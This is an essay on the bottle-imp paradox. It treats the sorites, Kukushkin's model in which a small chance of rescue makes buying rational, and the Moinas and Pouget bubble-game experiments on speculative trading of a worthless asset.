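A closer counterpart would be a hundred traders who share the risk by drawing lots for places in a line. They agree to pass the bottle along it, with the first paying a dollar and the last one cent. Before the draw, each has a one per cent chance of the last place, so people who accept small risks of disaster might well sign up. But the trader who draws the last place has gained nothing so far, and will refuse to pay his cent unless somebody can force him to. The trader before him can foresee this and refuses too. The teacher can accept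 a bad Friday because she also benefits on Monday and Wednesday, whereas the last trader bears all the harm and the other ninety-nine get the benefit.

### Heaps, days and cents

The surprise examination, like the bottle, can look like a case of the sorites, the paradox of the heap. A surprise test is hard to imagine in a course with one class but easy to imagine in a course with a hundred, yet no single extra class seems to make the difference. Similarly, lowering a good price for the bottle by one cent never seems to make it a bad one.

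Lev and Kaplan (2017), in *Clear thinking, vague thinking and paradoxes*, attribute the heap paradox to the vagueness of the word "heap". If people watched somebody take grains from a heap one at a time, they would all agree at first that it was still a heap, but at some point they would begin to disagree. A precise definition removes the problem. If we call any collection of at least one grain a heap, then taking away a grain leaves a heap only if there were at least two, so the argument cannot continue past the last grain.

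We can try the same remedy on the bottle by replacing the word "reasonable" with a more precise test. We ask whether anyone who knows the rules, and wants above all not to end up with the bottle, would pay a given price. This test has little vagueness, but the argument works as well as before. It doesn't depend on the assumption that prices close together must be alike. If there were no coins between one cent and a thousand dollars, a buyer would refuse to pay a thousand dollars because nobody would pay one cent, even though the two prices are far apart.

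The argument *The Soritical Centipede* classifies as a sorites also uses only everyday ideas about rationality, and its premises all look highly plausible. For the bottle, something like a sorites may arise over how much real people know. A buyer at two cents may well know that nobody will pay one cent, and nobody at $1,000 knows as much about other people as the argument requires, but there is probably no exact price at which buyers stop knowing enough. This makes it vague where the argument stops applying to actual buyers, but it doesn't make the steps vague, because each still rests on a reason for refusing.

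## How a small chance of rescue can make buying rational

Kukushkin showed that a buyer at $1,000 can hope to resell the bottle even if everybody further down the line is rational. A tiny chance that the last owner will escape can be enough for the first person to buy.

### Kukushkin's model

The bottle can change hands at most *T* times along a line of people. The first person may take it, the second may then buy it from her, and so on up to person *T*, who has nobody to sell to. A person who refuses neither gains nor loses, and the trading stops there. An owner who sells the bottle gains *G*, and the one left with it loses *L*. If the first person pays three cents and each price is one cent lower than the one before, *T* is 3.

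Suppose a buyer thinks she will escape with probability *q*. Her expected payoff is *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*, which is zero or more when *q* is at least *L*/(*L* + *G*). This ratio, π, is the *escape threshold*, the lowest probability of escape at which taking the bottle is worthwhile. It is 1/2 if the loss equals the gain, and 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain.

When the last owner has no way out, backward induction applies as before and the bottle never changes hands in any equilibrium. Private information makes no difference, because everyone knows that the last potential buyer would refuse the bottle regardless of what he had heard.

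Kukushkin then adds a *bailout*, an event with probability *p* that lets the final owner escape with the same gain as everybody else. He also gives people different information about whether it will happen. If *p* is at least π^*T*, and only then, this private information can be structured so that there is an equilibrium in which the first person is sure to buy.

A smaller *p* would not be enough. The first buyer must have at least a π chance of reselling. If she resells, the second buyer must also have had at least a π chance, and so must each later buyer until the last, who needs at least a π chance of a bailout. Multiplying these chances shows that the bottle goes all the way down the line and ends in a bailout with a probability of at least π^*T*. The overall probability of a bailout must therefore be at least π^*T*.

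### Three buyers and a one-in-eight chance

An example with three people shows that π^*T* can also be enough. Alice can buy at three cents, Ben at two cents and Clara at one cent. The loss equals the gain, so π is 1/2 and the required probability of a bailout is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. One of four states holds, and all three know the probabilities. Alice gets no signal about which state it is, while Ben and Clara each get a private signal, either good or bad.

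| State | Probability | Ben's signal | Clara's signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailout | 1/8 | Good | Good | All three buy and escape |
| Clara stuck | 1/8 | Good | Good | All three buy, and Clara loses |
| Ben stuck | 1/4 | Good | Bad | Alice and Ben buy, and Ben loses |
| Alice stuck | 1/2 | Bad | Bad | Only Alice buys, and she loses |

If Clara gets a good signal, either there will be a bailout or she will be stuck with the bottle. Both are equally likely, so she believes she has a 1/2 chance of escaping and is willing to buy. If she gets a bad signal, she knows there will be no bailout and refuses to buy.

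If Ben gets a good signal, three states remain possible, with a total probability of 1/2. Clara buys from him in two of them, which have a total probability of 1/4, so his chance of escaping is again 1/2. If he gets a bad signal, he knows that Clara has one too, so he refuses to buy. Alice knows only that Ben will get a good signal half the time, so her chance of escaping is also 1/2.

Alice thinks a bailout has only a one-in-eight chance, much less than she would need if she were relying on it directly. But she is relying on Ben, who is relying on Clara, and only Clara needs to think a bailout has an even chance. In seven cases out of eight, one of them ends up stuck with the bottle, even though none of them reasoned badly.

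Sorensen's idea of a blindspot left open whether a rational buyer with ordinary wishes could be stuck in this way. In this example she can, even if everybody's rationality is common knowledge. The premise that no rational person buys at the last price is false here, because Clara sometimes does, and Ben and Alice cannot be sure when.

### Longer lines and larger losses

The required chance of rescue falls quickly as the number of transfers grows. If the loss is nine times the gain, the required chance is about 0.35 for 10 transfers, 0.005 for 50 and 0.00003 for 100.

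With 100 transfers, the last person still needs to be 90 per cent sure of a bailout before she buys. She can be that sure because, at the minimum value of *p*, the bottle hardly ever reaches her. Each buyer faces a one-in-ten chance that the next person will refuse, so on average only about ten people buy. In the few cases where everybody gets a good signal, there is usually a bailout.

The formula also gives the starting price at which a given chance of rescue is enough to make buying rational. Suppose a bailout has one chance in a million and the price falls by a cent at each sale. If the loss is nine times the gain, 132 transfers are enough, so the first person could pay $1.32. The starting price would have to be $13.75 if the loss is 99 times the gain, and about $138,000 if it is a million times the gain. At $1,000, buying could be rational even with a loss more than 7,000 times the gain.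 This supports the common feeling that a high price is safer, although the result depends on people having suitable information.

In this model, a small chance of rescue can't make buying rational for someone who regards Stevenson's hell as infinitely bad. As *L* grows without limit, π approaches 1, and 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is still 1. The probability of a bailout would therefore have to be 1, however high the starting price.

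### Limits of the result

The theorem proves that a suitable game exists, not that people will trade in every game with a long line and a possible bailout. In the example, Clara gets a good signal only if Ben does, and the probabilities fit together exactly, but the people of Honolulu in Stevenson's story have no such arrangement.

If everyone has the same information, a long line does not lower the probability of a bailout needed to make buying rational. Suppose Alice, Ben and Clara know only that a bailout has a probability of 1/8. Clara refuses because she needs 1/2, Ben foresees this and refuses, and Alice foresees Ben's refusal and refuses too. The probability of a bailout must therefore reach π, the probability the last buyer needs. For a line of 100 people with a loss nine times the gain, the required probability is 0.9 instead of 0.00003.

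Even with the right signals, people may not buy, because the basic construction also has an equilibrium in which everyone always refuses. At the exact minimum, Clara gains nothing on average by buying after a good signal, so she can equally well refuse. If she does, Ben and Alice should refuse too. Kukushkin amends the construction so that this second equilibrium disappears when *p* is greater than π^*T*.

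A slightly higher chance of rescue can make buying rational. In this example, the signals and the threshold of 1/2 stay the same, but the bailout has probability 0.216, and Clara, Ben and Alice are stuck with probabilities 0.144, 0.24 and 0.4. Anyone who buys without a bad signal then escapes with probability 0.6. So if the bottle reaches Clara and she has a good signal, she is better off buying. Ben can work this out, so he also buys after a good signal, and by the same backward induction so does Alice.

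### Reckless outsiders and financial pyramids

Kukushkin suggests reading the bailout as the arrival of a reckless outsider who, like the boatswain, takes the bottle despite the danger. This person still has to pay a coin, so rational buyers must stop one coin above the lowest possible price. The private information could then be gossip about whether such a person is in port.

The model applies to financial pyramids in the same way. A person may know that the scheme must collapse and that everyone else in it knows this too. She can still sensibly join, without assuming that the next member is a fool, if she thinks that somebody may eventually cover the last member's loss and that people further along may have better reason to expect this.

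The bottle differs from a pure pyramid scheme because the imp creates wealth. Two owners can gain *G* while a third loses *L*, and the sums need not balance. A pure pyramid only moves money from later members to earlier ones, so their gains and losses add up to zero at best. If the members start from the same view of the odds, they can all expect a profit only if money may come in from outside, and the expected bailout must be large enough to pay for those profits.

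### The bubble game

Unlike Kukushkin's buyers, real ones may not calculate perfectly. In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2013) tested how people behave in a related situation by having them trade an asset that everyone knew was worthless, so the only reason to buy it was to resell it.

Three players form a market and are equally likely to be first, second or third in line, but nobody tells them their position. The first price is always a power of ten: half the time it is 1, a quarter of the time 10, an eighth of the time 100, and so on. Each later price is ten times the previous one. Every player starts with one euro, and the experimenter, acting as an outside financier, puts up the rest of the price. A player who refuses to buy keeps the euro. A player who buys ends up with ten euros if they can resell and nothing if they can't.

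In Kukushkin's terms, the gain is nine euros and the loss is one, so the escape threshold is only 1/10. A player who cares only about average earnings should buy whenever the chance of reselling is above 1/10.

Some sessions had a cap on the first price. With a cap of 1, the only possible prices are 1, 10 and 100, so every player can tell who is last. With a cap of 10,000, the highest possible price is 1,000,000, and a player who sees 100 has a four in seven chance of being last.

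A cap on the first price rules out buying if rationality is common knowledge, even when nobody in the market is offered the highest possible price. Moinas and Pouget (2015) explain this using a classroom version of the game with a cap of 100. Anyone offered 10,000 would know that he was last and refuse. Anyone offered 1,000 would therefore refuse too, and so on down to 1. A player offered 1 knows that the others will be offered 10 and 100, so no one in her market will be offered 10,000. But she must still consider what people would do at that price, just as someone buying the bottle for $1,000 must consider what people would do at one cent.

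Without a cap, nobody can be certain of being last, and buying can be an equilibrium. If everyone else buys, a player who sees 100 or more has a three in seven chance of reselling, so buying is worth about 4.29 euros on average, compared with the one euro she keeps by refusing. Everyone refusing is also an equilibrium. This resembles selling the bottle for money that can be divided forever.

### Who bought the worthless asset

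In the experiment, 234 business students at the University of Toulouse each played once. Moinas and Pouget ran three sets of sessions with caps of 1, 100 and 10,000, and a fourth with no cap.

Of the 29 students who knew they were last, three bought. With a cap, 77 per cent of those who saw a price of 1 or 10 bought, and 92 per cent did when the cap was highest. Without a cap, everybody who saw 1 or 10 bought, but only 54 per cent bought among those who saw higher prices and might therefore be last.

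Among students with a similar risk of being last, those who needed three or more steps of reasoning to rule out buying bought more often than those who needed one or two. Moinas and Pouget call this rise in buying further from the highest price a snowball effect.

Their main explanation is that people make mistakes, but less often when those mistakes would cost them more, and expect the same of others. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. In the bubble game, a player buys with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(λ(1 − *u*))), where *u* is the number of euros she expects to end up with if she buys, and λ measures how strongly people respond to differences in earnings. When λ is zero, players are equally likely to buy or not, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing what pays best.

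Moinas and Pouget work this out for a cap of 1, using λ = 0.3, the value that best fits all their data. The last player expects to earn nothing from buying and so buys only by mistake, with probability 43 per cent. The second player can therefore expect to earn about 4.3 euros from buying, and buys with probability 73 per cent. That raises the first player's expected earnings from buying to about 7.3 euros and her probability of buying to 87 per cent.

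The account gets the direction right but greatly overstates how many people buy when they know they are last. Only about 10 per cent did. According to Moinas and Pouget, λ has to be this low mainly because students bought less often than they should have at prices far from the cap.

A second explanation fits the data about as well in the sessions where some players did not know their position. In this account, people group prices together and expect average behaviour within each group, rather than estimating what the next player will do at one exact price. A player offered a price of 10 when the cap is 1 might think about how often people buy in general, and so overestimate the chance that the next player will buy at 100. Someone offered the bottle for two cents could make the same mistake if she had noticed only that people usually manage to sell it.

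The theory that each player thinks he reasons more deeply than the others fitted worse overall. Without a cap, it implies the same rate of buying at every price, but the students bought much less often when they might be last.

Buying was generally profitable. The average student earned 3.35 euros, while refusing guaranteed one euro. The experimenters paid for every purchase, so these profits are not evidence that a group of traders can get rich by selling one another a worthless asset.

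### Learning from repeated play

Hong, Moinas and Pouget (2018), in *Learning in Speculative Bubbles*, had 132 Toulouse students play 10 or 20 rounds in changing groups. The first round reproduced the earlier pattern, in which students bought more often when they had a lower chance of being last or more steps of reasoning to do. The replication is useful, but two of the three researchers had designed the original experiment, and both experiments used students from the same university.

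With a cap of 1, students gradually stopped buying. In the ten-round sessions, the proportion of markets in which even the first player refused rose from 30 per cent to 80 per cent. With a cap of 10,000, buying did not decline. From the second round on, everybody who saw a price of 1 bought, and buying at 10, 100 and 1,000 seemed to increase.

Students did become less likely to buy after they bought and failed to resell. But far from the cap, few people have that experience at first, and many see a purchase pay off. When Hong and colleagues simulated players who learn in this way, buying increased before it died out. The former owners in Honolulu had likewise learned that the bottle was a good investment, and they would not have learned about the last cent from their own experience.

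### From the bubble game to the bottle

Prices in the bubble game rise towards a cap, while the bottle's prices fall towards a last price. In both cases, the buyer may not find another buyer. But only three people play each round of the bubble game, so a player who sees a price of 1 under a high cap is certain that her market will end long before it reaches the highest possible price. The bottle has no fixed number of owners, and its buyers know exactly how many lower prices remain.

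The students also faced much smaller stakes. With an escape threshold of 1/10, the three mistaken purchases out of 29 are almost exactly enough to justify buying one step earlier, even for a buyer with no private information about a bailout. If the loss were nine times the gain, a buyer would need a nine-in-ten chance of reselling. People would presumably also be more careful about buying at the last price if they risked hell instead of a euro.

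But a single refusal ends the bubble game, while the bottle's owner can keep asking, so she may find a buyer even if such people are rare.
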